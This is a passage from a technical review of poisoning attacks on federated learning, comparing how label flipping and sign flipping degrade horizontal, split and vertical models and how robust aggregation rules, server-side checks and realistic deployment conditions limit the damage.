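where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average feature vector of client $k$. The bound holds however many labels the client changes.

The poisoned clients can then move the average by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's error is at most $\rho \xi$, where $\rho$ measures the rule's quality and cannot be below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ as long as that is less than 1. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the global model above.) With one poisoned client in ten, averaging has an error of at most $0.1A$, while the best possible robust rule cannot guarantee an error below $0.125\xi$. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is less than $1.25\xi$.

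If clients hold similar data, $\xi$ is small compared with $A$, and the robust rule does better than averaging. But if each client holds a single class that no other client has, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, and Peng and colleagues show that no rule that treats clients alike can then improve on averaging by more than a constant factor. The table gives the squared gradient that remains after long training, as a multiple of $\xi^2$. It omits constant factors, so it shows how each error grows but not its exact size. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average.

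| Rule | Remaining error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned client either changed each label $b$ to $9-b$ or replaced it with the label that was least likely under the current model. When each client held one class, averaging was the most accurate aggregation rule for all three models tested, though every rule was less accurate than attack-free training. The trimmed mean failed altogether on the two neural networks.

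When clients held similar data, averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression, although it did about as well as most of them for the neural networks. The argument for averaging is thus strongest under extreme heterogeneity, where each client holds one class that no other client has. It also applies only to attackers who follow the protocol after changing their labels. Averaging gives the server no protection if one of them starts sending arbitrary updates.

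### Both attacks in one experiment

*FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) tested sign flipping and label flipping on the same system. Ten clients trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 60 rounds on moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. Three of them attacked from the first round, either by reversing their finished updates and scaling them by 3 or by changing every label $y$ to $9-y$ and training normally. The server held 500 correctly labelled images, which FLTrust used as its root dataset.

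FedReason replaces the fixed aggregation rule with Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 5.5. Every ten rounds, the model runs code on the server to examine the clients' updates and can test a few candidate combinations on the 500 images. It then writes a short program that combines the updates until the next call. The table gives final accuracy and the attackers' average share of the combined update.

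| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Attackers' share, sign flipping | Attackers' share, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.34% | 10.00% | 78.93% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.94% | 57.17% | 71.19% | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.07% | 51.44% | 71.94% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Krum | 52.95% | 51.82% | 52.70% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| FLTrust | 87.81% | 85.95% | 86.20% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
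| FedReason | 87.77% | 85.24% | 84.94% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

Under averaging, the three sign-flipping clients had 29.1% of the weight and a multiplier of 3, which leaves $1 - 0.291 \times 4 = -0.16$ of the honest step. The model therefore moves slightly the wrong way each round, and accuracy stayed at chance, as the formulas predict. When the same three clients flipped labels instead, they reduced accuracy under averaging by about eight percentage points.

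Under label flipping, the median and the trimmed mean each lost about 14 points and did worse than averaging. Both rules cut the influence of sign-flipping clients to about a third of what it was under averaging but barely reduced that of label-flipping clients, which may explain the result. The false updates from label flipping lay among the honest ones, so the rules discarded honest values about as often as false ones.

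Label flipping lowered Krum's score only slightly, from 52.95% to 52.70%, although 52.70% was the lowest score in that column. As in earlier tests, heterogeneous data hurt Krum more than the attackers did, and it almost always avoided them.

Each attack result comes from two runs, and the results for averaging under label flipping had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The gap between sign flipping and label flipping under averaging is far too large to be due to chance, but averaging's lead of nearly eight points over the median is less certain.

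The logs also show that some attacks were easier to detect than others. In round 1 of one sign-flipping run, three updates were about three times as long as the median, pointed in similar directions, and had a cosine of about −0.2 with the mean of the other seven. Based on this pattern, the language model excluded all three from the start. It relied on comparisons between pairs of clients, because a ready-made summary of the updates had flagged all seven honest clients. The three long updates had dominated the averages that the summary used for comparison. If the attackers had used a multiplier of 1, their updates would not have stood out by length.

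Label flipping took longer to find. In one run, FedReason's program excluded one attacker from round 5 onward for its unusually long updates, and the language model identified the other two in round 11. The three attackers' updates resembled one another and changed the network's final layer more than honest updates did. On the server's labelled images, the attackers' models scored 5.6% to 13.4%, against 37.6% for an honest client with unusual data. In the other run, the program let all three attackers back in for one round before excluding them permanently.

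FedReason scored about one point below FLTrust on average and was worse in all four paired comparisons. FedReason did not need to train a model on the server, and its calls to the language model cost $0.79 per run. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the server inspects updates.

False labels are hard to identify because honest training also lowers the score of a class that is missing from a client's data. In a run without attackers, the language model wrongly classified two clients as having flipped the labels of class 9 because they strongly lowered its score. They had no images of that class. FedReason excluded them for 36 of the last 40 rounds. The two clients were training a smaller version of the network, which ended at 53.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% in the other run.

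### A result in favour of trimming

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026), ten of 50 clients relabelled each MNIST digit as the next one, and the server sampled ten clients per round for 100 rounds. The trimmed mean did better than averaging. The paper reports means and standard deviations over five runs. Dynamic trust weights each client partly by how its update changes accuracy on 1,000 labelled images held by the server.

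| Rule | Moderately heterogeneous | Strongly heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 72.8% ± 32.8 | 79.6% ± 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% ± 28.3 | 89.4% ± 10.4 |
| Dynamic trust | 98.4% ± 0.1 | 96.4% |

The trimmed mean's lead on moderately heterogeneous data means little because the five runs varied so much. Some of the variation may come from which clients the server sampled in the final round. About one round in ten includes at least four attackers, and a bad final round would lower the reported accuracy. Still, plain averaging reached an average of only 72.8% on MNIST under label flipping, compared with 98.6% without attackers, so the attack can seriously reduce its accuracy.

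The amount of trimming may explain part of the disagreement with *FedReason*. Shrestha and Joshi dropped one value at each end and kept eight, while Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues dropped three at each end and kept four. Heavier trimming discards more honest values and helps little if the false values are not at the ends. The data, networks and shares of attackers also differed, so no single experiment shows when averaging is the better choice.

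Labelled data on the server made a larger and more consistent difference in both studies. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Das and Sen, 2026) extended this approach with a method called FedAOT. After each round, the server tests the combined model on its own labelled data, calculates how the loss would change with each client's weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% when 20% of clients changed every label to the next one and 97.8% when 90% did. A 90% share is far above the limit of one half for rules that use only the updates.

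### Network traffic

The study by Nowroozi and colleagues appears to rank the attacks differently. They trained a classifier to separate harmless from malicious network traffic, with two clients, one of them poisoned, and concluded that label flipping failed while feature poisoning succeeded. To poison the features, they took the column that mattered most to the classifier and replaced some of its training values with values drawn at random from the same column. On CIC, one of their two datasets, the model's accuracy was 96.8% without an attack.

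| Poisoned share of one client's records | Label flipping | Feature poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 96.4% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 86.1% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 96.8% |

"Failed" here means that the attack was easy to notice. Nowroozi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if accuracy and the attack success rate both reached 40%. For label flipping, they measured the success rate as accuracy on test data with every label reversed. In a two-class problem, that equals 100% minus the ordinary accuracy, so label flipping could count as successful only if accuracy was between 40% and 60%.

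For feature poisoning, the success rate seems to be the model's accuracy on test data with the key column altered. If so, a high rate means that the model still classified the altered records correctly, which does not show that the attack succeeded.

The accuracies follow no pattern. Poisoning more of the data often did less harm, and poisoning 1% of one client's labels, or 0.5% of all records, supposedly turned an excellent classifier into one that was almost always wrong. The models were probably barely trained, since the clients' loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes equal probability. A tiny change could therefore switch most predictions from one class to the other. The learning rate was also random, which could have produced such changes without any attack. The study is therefore weak evidence about which attack is more harmful.

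### Labels in a split model

SplitFed learning combines federated averaging with a model divided between client and server. Each client runs its records through the first layers and sends the outputs and labels to the main server. The main server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns gradients, as the active party does in a vertical system. A second server averages the clients' first layers. Unlike the parties in a vertical system, the clients hold different records with the same features, and each has labels it could falsify.

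A false label can do harm in two places here. The main server trains its own layers on it directly, and the gradient it returns also misdirects the client's layers. Ismail and Shukla (2023) measured the result in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* with three attacks:

- In the untargeted attack, malicious clients gave all their records the same label.
- In the targeted attack, they relabelled one class as another.
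- In the distance-based attack, they also relabelled one class, but chose the new label from the records that looked least like it.

The table shows accuracy when 40% of clients were malicious, which was two of five for heartbeat recordings and four of ten for MNIST. However, the paper's text gives the share as 20% for the untargeted MNIST result.

| Data | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
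|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, five classes | 88.9% | 26.5% | 82.6% | 75.5% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 96.5% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |

The poisoned heartbeat model assigned most recordings to one class. It found 98% of the heartbeats in that class, but only 11% of its predictions of that class were correct. Poisoning harmed the MNIST model much less, as expected, since 60% of the labels for each digit were still right. Ismail and Shukla don't explain why the heartbeat model did not benefit similarly.

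The untargeted attack did more harm when clients held more layers. Moving the split one layer deeper lowered accuracy under attack from 33.9% to 26.5% on heartbeat data, and moving it two layers deeper lowered it from 89.9% to 86.1% on MNIST. Ismail and Shukla attribute this to the attacker controlling more of the model. They did not test sign flipping, so their results do not show whether a split model is more sensitive to reversed messages than to false labels. A passive party in a vertical system has no labels, so it could not run any of these three attacks.

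## How much of the threat survives in deployed systems, 2022–2026

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker between 10% and 50% of the clients. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 10% would mean 100 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such results are of little use for judging the risk to a real service. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses federated training for its keyboard.

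### What a compromised phone costs

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take over their operating systems, rent access to an existing botnet, or hijack a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training code. At $25 a phone, buying 0.1% of a billion phones would alone cost $25 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could reach 10% of the phones would probably control the server too, and would not need to attack through clients.

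They therefore consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who alter updates, and 0.1% for those who can only alter training data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, since nobody has measured the share in a real service. Chen and colleagues, who also set out to be realistic, assume 1% to 10%.

The strongest attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested is a form of sign flipping. Each malicious client trains to increase the loss, then adjusts the length of its update to suit the server's rule. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, they simulated 34,000 clients and drew 50 per round. They tested three defenses: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, and capping the length of updates. Each kept the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point or less at realistic shares of malicious clients, and in most settings at 1% too. In a longer test of 5,000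 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under capping. The result for capping matters most in practice, because capping takes hardly more computation than averaging.

### The threshold at realistic shares

The threshold formula for plain averaging supports part of this case. When attackers hold a share $p$ of the weight, $1 - p(1+s)$ of the honest step remains.

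| Attackers' share | Step left, $s = 1$ | Step left, $s = 4$ | Multiplier that stops training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.95% | 9,999 |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 99 |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 9 |
| 30% | 40% | −50% | 2.3 |

When 1% of clients are malicious, simply reversing their updates has little visible effect, and they have to send updates 99 times the normal length to stop training. A server can prevent this by capping every update at the typical honest length. At 10%, the cap still matters because updates 9 times the normal length would otherwise be enough. At 30%, even modest scaling reverses training, and with heterogeneous data the attack may succeed without any scaling.

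### Drawing clients at random

Many attack papers put a fixed number of attackers in every round, although large services draw their clients at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that when a server draws 10 of its 100 clients per round, an attacker must compromise at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four clients in a round.

The calculation treats each of the ten draws as an independent 71% chance of picking an attacker. The probability of picking four or more attackers is then 99.1%. With 70 compromised clients it would be 98.9%, just too low. But a server wouldn't pick the same client twice in one round. Without repeats, 69 compromised clients are enough, so the published figure is slightly too high.

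A more serious objection is that an attack doesn't need four attackers in almost every round. The next table is for the same system, without repeats.

| Compromised clients | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | none |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 3 | 98% | 35% |

With 30 compromised clients and $s = 4$, three attackers in a round are enough to reverse the step, which happens in 63% of rounds. The average step is −50% of the honest one, as in the first table. Random sampling doesn't change this average because the expected share of attackers in the sample equals their share of all clients.

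Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row, which is the chance that one particular client is drawn in all five. If the attacker has ten clients and needs at least one of them to be drawn each round, the chance is about 13%, and over hundreds of rounds such a run becomes very likely.

Small samples can even be a weakness for a server with a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) proves how large the sample must be to keep attackers below a chosen limit in every round. If the server wants a 99% chance that attackers never make up half the sample in 500 rounds, then by the paper's formula 9 clients per round are enough when 1% of all clients are attackers, 25 when 10% are, and 129 when 30% are. With one client per round, any attacker who is drawn fully controls that round.

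Sampling helps a very large service because attackers are a tiny share of its clients. If 0.01% of clients are attackers and the server samples 50 per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. If the server also caps update lengths, that attacker removes about 4% of one round's step, and the following rounds usually include no attacker.

### Is plain averaging safe too?

Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and conclude that even unprotected averaging is highly robust in large services, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report in their introduction that accuracy on FEMNIST fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients were attackers, which would be a serious loss for most services. In their results section, they put the loss at about two points.

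They also measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. Against averaging, their attackers multiply the malicious update by up to $10^{20}$, and according to the paper, selecting even one such client prevents any further learning. In the FEMNIST set-up, 0.01% is about three clients, and the server would select at least one of them within 500 rounds in roughly nine runs out of ten. The reported accuracy is therefore probably the model's best score before the server first selected an attacker. A server that saved the model at that point could restore it, but the final model would be useless.

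Cao and Gong (2022) raise a related objection in *MPAF*, arguing that security depends on the worst case and that an attacker selected shortly before training ends can ruin the model, even if such timing is unlikely. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes a better measure for untargeted attacks, the average loss of accuracy over the last tenth of the training rounds.

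However, that study does not apply the measure to sign flipping. Its software includes one attack that flips the signs of local gradients and another that reverses the whole update, but the published results omit untargeted attacks because they were incomplete. The measurements cover only backdoors, in systems with 100 clients and no defence. Under realistic conditions, several backdoors became weaker or less stable, especially on hospital and shopping records, while some still worked well on images and text.

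These findings may not carry over to sign-flipping. Chen and colleagues don't let attackers enlarge their updates, because doing so visibly lowers the model's ordinary accuracy. Backdoor attackers have to avoid that loss, but untargeted attackers aim to cause it. The study's broad conclusion, that laboratory tests overstate the risk of poisoning, therefore remains untested for sign-flipping.

### Cheap fake clients

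The cost argument assumes that the attacker has to break into real people's phones. Cao and Gong reply that an attacker can create fake clients much more cheaply by running software that imitates an Android phone. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), a study of both kinds of malicious client, agrees, noting that one machine can emulate many clients at once.

A fake client has no genuine data, so it can't compute an honest update to reverse. It does receive the global model, though, and can reverse the model's last change instead. If the model moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the fake client sends

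$$-\lambda\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Cao and Gong call this the history attack and set $\lambda$ to a million. They added fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones and trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and shopping records. With ten fake clients, models trained with plain averaging did no better than random guessing on any of the three datasets. By the formula, a $\lambda$ of about 100 would have been enough to stop training.

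Simple defences coped much better with this reversal than with *MPAF*'s own attack, which pulls the model towards a fixed bad model in every round. On the shopping records, with 100 fake clients and a trimmed mean, the reversal lowered accuracy by at most four points, while *MPAF*'s attack lowered it by 32. On the clothing pictures, the trimmed mean combined with a cap on update lengths reached at best 68% accuracy under *MPAF*'s attack, compared with 85% without an attack or a cap. Results with the trimmed mean barely changed when the server drew 1% of clients per round instead of all of them, as expected if sampling leaves the attackers' share unchanged.

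Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately exclude fake clients, arguing that if someone can operate millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. *XFED* warns that verification may expose fake clients, and suggests instead using malware that alters updates on each infected phone without contacting the others. Plain sign flipping needs no contact between phones either, but an attacker would still have to infect enough of them.

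The disagreement therefore depends largely on identity checks and scale. An attacker would need about ten million fake phones to make up 1% of a billion-phone service, and adding that many unnoticed is hard. In a service with a thousand clients and open registration, an attacker could reach the same share with ten programs on a few computers.

### What the platforms provide

Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, Flower, IBM's platform and Alibaba's FederatedScope, include Krum or related rules. Six of the 14 are only research simulators. Of the eight that support real deployments, six list no defence, including WeBank's FATE and Huawei's MindSpore Federated.

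This supports the worry that many operators would start with an unprotected average, but it doesn't establish how real services are configured, since a company can add a length cap or check the model before releasing it. Privacy features can make checks harder. Four of the nine industrial platforms list secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to let the server see only the combined update. The server then can't measure and shorten each client's update, so the cap has to be part of the cryptographic protocol.

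Defences may also be worth having for accidents. Al-Masri describes sign flipping as a model of a malfunctioning device, with no attacker involved, but gives no example from a real system. A programmer could cause one by subtracting the new weights from the old instead of the other way round. The cost of a botnet would not limit such a bug, since a faulty software release could put it on a large share of clients at once. The bug would normally have a multiplier of 1, so it would have to affect clients with half the total aggregation weight to stop training.

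### A few institutions in every round

In a consortium of banks or hospitals, every institution usually takes part in every round, so a malicious member is usually present each time and makes up a substantial share of the participants. One attacker among five equally weighted members makes up 20% of every round. If update size isn't capped, that attacker can stop training by reversing its update and multiplying it by 4. With three members, a multiplier of 2 is enough, and with two, the attacker only has to change the sign.

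Robust aggregation rules work only if enough members are honest. The median can withstand one attacker among three members, while Krum needs at least five members to do so. In vertical training, parties hold different features, so their messages aren't comparable and these rules have no majority to rely on.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely for other reasons. Institutions sign contracts, employ professional security staff and would risk prosecution. An outsider would have to break into a bank's systems and keep access throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. *XFED* likewise dismisses coordinated attacks across several institutions, but one member can cause a small consortium to fail.

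Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions and had some of their customers supply mislabelled data, either spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. Even plain averaging withstood this, because honest customers or honest institutions far outnumbered the others. The experiments didn't test an institution that falsifies its own update, a possibility the paper rules out by argument alone. A consortium's protection therefore depends mainly on knowing its members and being able to hold them to account.

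### No known real attack

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a sign-flipping attack, or any other poisoning attack, on a deployed federated system. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, promises examples from healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles, but its abstract names no incident. *XFED* describes an attack on Google's keyboard that is explicitly hypothetical, and its real examples are of ordinary malware, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment.

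The lack of cases fits the sceptics' view that attackers have easier ways to profit, but it is limited evidence because an attack could go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A rival could benefit from such a loss.

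## What flipping a sign does when parties hold different features

Sign flipping harms horizontal training because the server averages messages that all estimate the same quantity. Robust rules can limit the harm because honest clients roughly agree. In the lending example, the bank and the telecoms firm send numbers that describe the same customers but measure different things. So neither the threshold formula nor the robust rules apply to vertical training, and a sign flip that would ruin a horizontal model can leave a vertical one unharmed.

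### Messages with nothing to compare them to

For customer 102, the bank's embedding was 0.3 and the telecoms firm's was 0.2. Suppose a retailer joins and sends 5. The median of the three numbers is 0.3, but using it would discard what the telecoms firm and the retailer know. The 5 isn't suspicious, because an embedding has no natural unit. If a party doubles all its embeddings, the top model can halve the weight it gives them and make the same predictions.

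*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), a defence against vertical backdoors, identifies this as the main obstacle to reusing horizontal defences. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) describes a second difference. In horizontal training, an attacker supplies only some of the records and averaging dilutes its update, whereas a vertical attacker supplies some of the features of every record, with no averaging to dilute them.

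Honest parties can also disagree. A customer may pay every loan instalment on time and every phone bill late, and the bank wants the phone data because it can contradict the bank's own. A vote among three parties would not settle such a case, since the outvoted party may hold the only informative feature. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) that a party's influence on a prediction depends on how important its features are, so the number of attackers is a poor guide to how much damage they can do.

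Qiu and colleagues add that if one of two parties is malicious, it is impossible to determine whose features give the correct class. They compare this to the Two Generals Paradox, in which two generals try to agree on a time of attack through messengers who may not arrive. The comparison is loose because both generals in the paradox are loyal.

Some redundancy remains if the parties' features are correlated, and Cho and colleagues' defence relies on this. Suppose the bank's feature and the firm's embedding are normally distributed with mean zero and a correlation of 0.3. They have the same sign for about 60% of customers. If the firm flipped the sign for half the customers at random, the bank could guess which ones by looking for mismatched signs, but it would be right only 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be right 86% of the time, but it could already predict most of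 what the firm sends and would have little reason to involve the firm.

### A party that always negates its embeddings

The active party does have one thing to check embeddings against, which is the labels. It is easy to work out from first principles what this means for a linear top model. Let the bank's embedding be $b$ and the firm's $h$, and let the bank learn a weight for each:

$$\hat y = u\,b + v\,h$$

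If the firm always sends $-h$, the bank's training finds that the opposite weight fits the labels best, and

$$u\,b + (-v)(-h) = u\,b + v\,h$$

Every prediction is the same as before. A horizontal client that flipped the sign of its updates would work against the model in every round, but here the firm has only changed the sign convention of its embedding. If the bank draws its starting weights at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, the flip doesn't put training at a disadvantage at the start, on average.

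This requires the firm to account for the flipped sign when it trains its bottom model. With $h = \theta x$, the firm sends $-\theta x$, whose derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-x$, so it has to multiply the gradient it receives by $-x$. If it omits the minus sign and multiplies by $x$, it moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the loss.

If the firm sends $-sh$, the bank can learn $-v/s$, so a multiplier other than 1 doesn't affect how good the best solution is. But it can make training unstable. Under squared loss, with an embedding of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, each of the bank's steps overshoots by more than the last once $s$ exceeds about 4.5. Sending $+5h$ would do the same damage as sending $-5h$, because the problem comes from the embedding's size, not its sign. The bank can prevent this instability by rescaling each party's embeddings to a standard variance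 before they enter the top model.

### Signs that change

To do harm with signs alone, the firm has to be inconsistent. Suppose it flips each training embedding independently with probability $p$. Assume squared loss, a fixed bottom model, and embeddings that have zero mean and are uncorrelated with the bank's. The best weight for an honest embedding is then

$$v = \frac{E[h\,y]}{E[h^2]}$$

where $E$ denotes the average over records. Flipping leaves the denominator unchanged, because $(-h)^2 = h^2$. In the numerator, a share $1-p$ of the records counts positively and a share $p$ negatively, so the bank learns the weight

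$$v' = (1-2p)\,v$$

At $p = 1/2$ the learned weight is zero, and the bank ends up with the model it would have had without the firm. At $p = 1$ the weight is $-v$, which is harmless as long as the firm keeps negating its embeddings. If the firm stops negating them when the model goes into use, its contribution is reversed. Suppose the bank's data adds 1 to a customer's score and the firm's data should add 2. The correct score is 3, but the reversed weight gives $1 - 2 = -1$. If the bank approves only customers with positive scores, it refuses this one.

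The firm could instead be honest throughout training and flip the sign only when the model is in use. Let $C$ be the amount by which the firm's honest data lowers the average squared loss, so that losing the firm raises that loss by $C$. The extra loss at prediction time is as follows.

| Chance of a flip, $p$ | Flips in training only | Flips in training and in use | Flips in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
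| 0.1 | $0.04C$ | $0.36C$ | $0.4C$ |
| 0.25 | $0.25C$ | $0.75C$ | $C$ |
| 0.5 | $C$ | $C$ | $2C$ |
| 0.75 | $2.25C$ | $0.75C$ | $3C$ |
| 1 | $4C$ | 0 | $4C$ |

The formulas behind the three columns are $4p^2C$, $4p(1-p)C$ and $4pC$. A party that behaves the same way in training and in use can never do more damage than it would by leaving, because the bank learns to ignore an unreliable sign. Changing behaviour between the two can do four times that damage. Flipping in use also takes fewer flips than flipping in training to do the same damage, and flipping one embedding in four is enough to match the damage from leaving.

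An attacker who acts during training doesn't need to flip signs at every step. With the learning rate and variance used above, each step closes a tenth of the gap between the bank's weight and the value that currently fits best. If the firm is honest until the last 22 steps and then negates everything, the weight falls from $v$ to about $-0.8v$. Seven steps bring it near zero. Real batches are noisy and learning rates usually shrink towards the end of training, so a late flip would take longer to work in practice.

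Reversing a contribution changes the decision only if that contribution is larger in size than the rest of the score. If the contributions are independent and normally distributed, the share of decisions that change is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of the attacker's and the honest parties' contributions. An attacker responsible for 10% of the variance in scores changes about 20% of decisions, and one responsible for half of it changes half. This is the sense in which importance replaces the horizontal attacker's share of clients.

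The formula $1-2p$ also depends on the assumption that the parties' embeddings are uncorrelated. With a correlation of $r$, the learned weight is

$$v' = \frac{(1-2p)(1-r^2)}{1-(1-2p)^2 r^2}\,v$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $p = 0.25$ this gives $0.4v$ instead of $0.5v$. The bank relies on the firm even less because the bank's own feature is uncorrupted and carries part of the same information.

Correlation would also help the bank notice if the firm negated all its embeddings during training and then switched to honest ones. A correlation of −0.3 would become 0.3, and about a hundred customers would be enough to reveal the change. The labels would reveal it too, but the bank doesn't learn whether a loan defaulted until months or years later.

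### Climbing the loss with returned gradients

A passive party can also reverse its training without flipping the sign of its messages. The telecoms firm can climb the loss, as in Li, Ngai and Voigt's version of sign flipping, by adding the gradient for its weight instead of subtracting it. In the first training step for customer 102, honest training raised $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.2. If the firm adds the gradient, $\theta$ falls to 0, and its next embedding for this customer will be 0 rather than 0.4. The firm needs no labels for this because the bank's gradient already reflects them.

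How much this harms the model depends on whether the bank can respond. If the top model multiplies an embedding $\theta x$ by a weight $v$, where $x$ has variance 1 and the correct value of $v\theta$ is $\beta$, the loss is $(v\theta - \beta)^2$ plus a constant. When the top model just adds the embeddings, $v$ is fixed at 1, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the gap between $\theta$ and $\beta$ grows by 10% a step.

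If the bank trains $v$, the two sides pull in opposite directions. For small steps, the product $v\theta$ changes each step by about

$$2\eta\,(\beta - v\theta)(\theta^2 - s\,v^2)$$

where $s$ is how much the firm enlarges its climbing steps. If the firm trained honestly, the last bracket would be $\theta^2 + v^2$ and the product would always move towards $\beta$. Under attack it moves towards $\beta$ only while $\theta^2$ is larger than $s v^2$.

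Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $s = 1$. If $v$ and $\theta$ both start at 1.5, their product starts at 2.25. The firm's climbing increases $\theta$, which helps the bank correct the product by lowering $v$. The product settles at 1, so the attack fails completely. If both weights start at 0.5, the product oscillates between about −0.25 and 0.25, and the firm's data is useless or misleading. Because the steps are not infinitely small, both weights slowly grow, and after a few hundred steps the product settles at 1 in this case too.

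A party that maximizes the loss is therefore most dangerous when the top model is fixed or learns slowly. An attacker can gain an advantage by taking larger steps. *KDk* (2024), a paper on label-stealing attacks, describes a passive party that scales up its learning rate while still minimizing the loss. Its embeddings improve faster than the other parties', and the top model comes to rely on them more. A party could in principle gain influence this way and then flip the sign of its gradients.

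### Reversed gradients from the active party

The bank can produce the same effect. If it returns 1 instead of −1 for customer 102, the firm follows the protocol exactly, multiplies the value by 2 and lowers $\theta$ to 0. The preceding analysis also applies here, except that the active party can reverse the training of every passive party at once. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes attackers who change their own learning process from those who train normally and alter only the gradients they send. Plain reversal belongs to the second group.

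Always negating embeddings is harmless because a trainable top model can learn to undo the flip. The firm, however, has no labels from which to learn that a gradient is flipped, so always negating gradients does harm. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that when a model is divided between a client and a server, as in SplitFed, the server's gradients fully determine what the client learns.

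Published attacks use this power for more specific ends, such as stealing private features, which Yao and colleagues demonstrated. Liu, Yi and Chen note that an active party can also plant a backdoor just by sending the gradients of a different loss. An active party has a less obvious motive for general damage, since it presumably wants a working model. Qiu and colleagues mention that parties share profits based on estimates of how much each party's data is worth, so a bank might conceivably want its partner's data to look worthless. A programming error is at least as plausible a cause of such damage.

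The firm would find it hard to notice the reversal. In Erdoğan and colleagues' detection method, the client trains the whole network by itself on about 1% of its data, records the gradients, and tests whether the server's gradients look like outliers by comparison. This requires labels, which a passive party doesn't have. An earlier method they describe checks whether records with the same label receive more similar gradients than records with different labels. It also needs labels, and it would miss a reversal anyway, because the angle between two vectors stays the same when both change sign.

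The firm can detect the reversal from a single message in one case, when the top model adds the embeddings and turns the sums into class probabilities with the softmax function. As Liu, Yi and Chen show, the gradient for one record then consists of the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second class is correct, the gradient is $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$. An honest gradient always has exactly one negative entry, while a reversed one, here $(-0.2, 0.5, -0.3)$, has exactly one positive entry, so the firm can tell them apart if there are three or more classes. The firm can also read every customer's label from this pattern, so active parties have reason to avoid this design. With two classes, every gradient has one positive and one negative entry, so the firm cannot detect a reversal this way.

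### When the top model is a network

Most vertical systems in the literature use a neural network as the top model. If its first layer forms weighted sums of the embeddings, the network can still undo a constant sign flip by negating the corresponding weights. This correction fails if a fixed operation, such as taking the larger of two values, combines the parties' embeddings, unless the bottom model can adjust.

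Random flips can do less harm than the linear formula predicts, because a network can learn to respond to the size of an embedding and ignore its sign. If unusually high and unusually low phone use both suggest fraud, flipping half the signs does no harm. Many bottom models also end in a step that replaces negative values with zero. Unflipped values are then never negative, so any negative value must have been flipped, and a network can learn to undo the flips by taking the absolute value.

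Classifiers usually train with a logarithmic loss instead of the squared one, and flipping then no longer shrinks the learned weight by a factor of exactly $1-2p$. If an embedding is always 1 or −1 and matches the label perfectly, its weight would grow without limit without flips, but flipping makes it settle at $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, as the margin did under label flipping.

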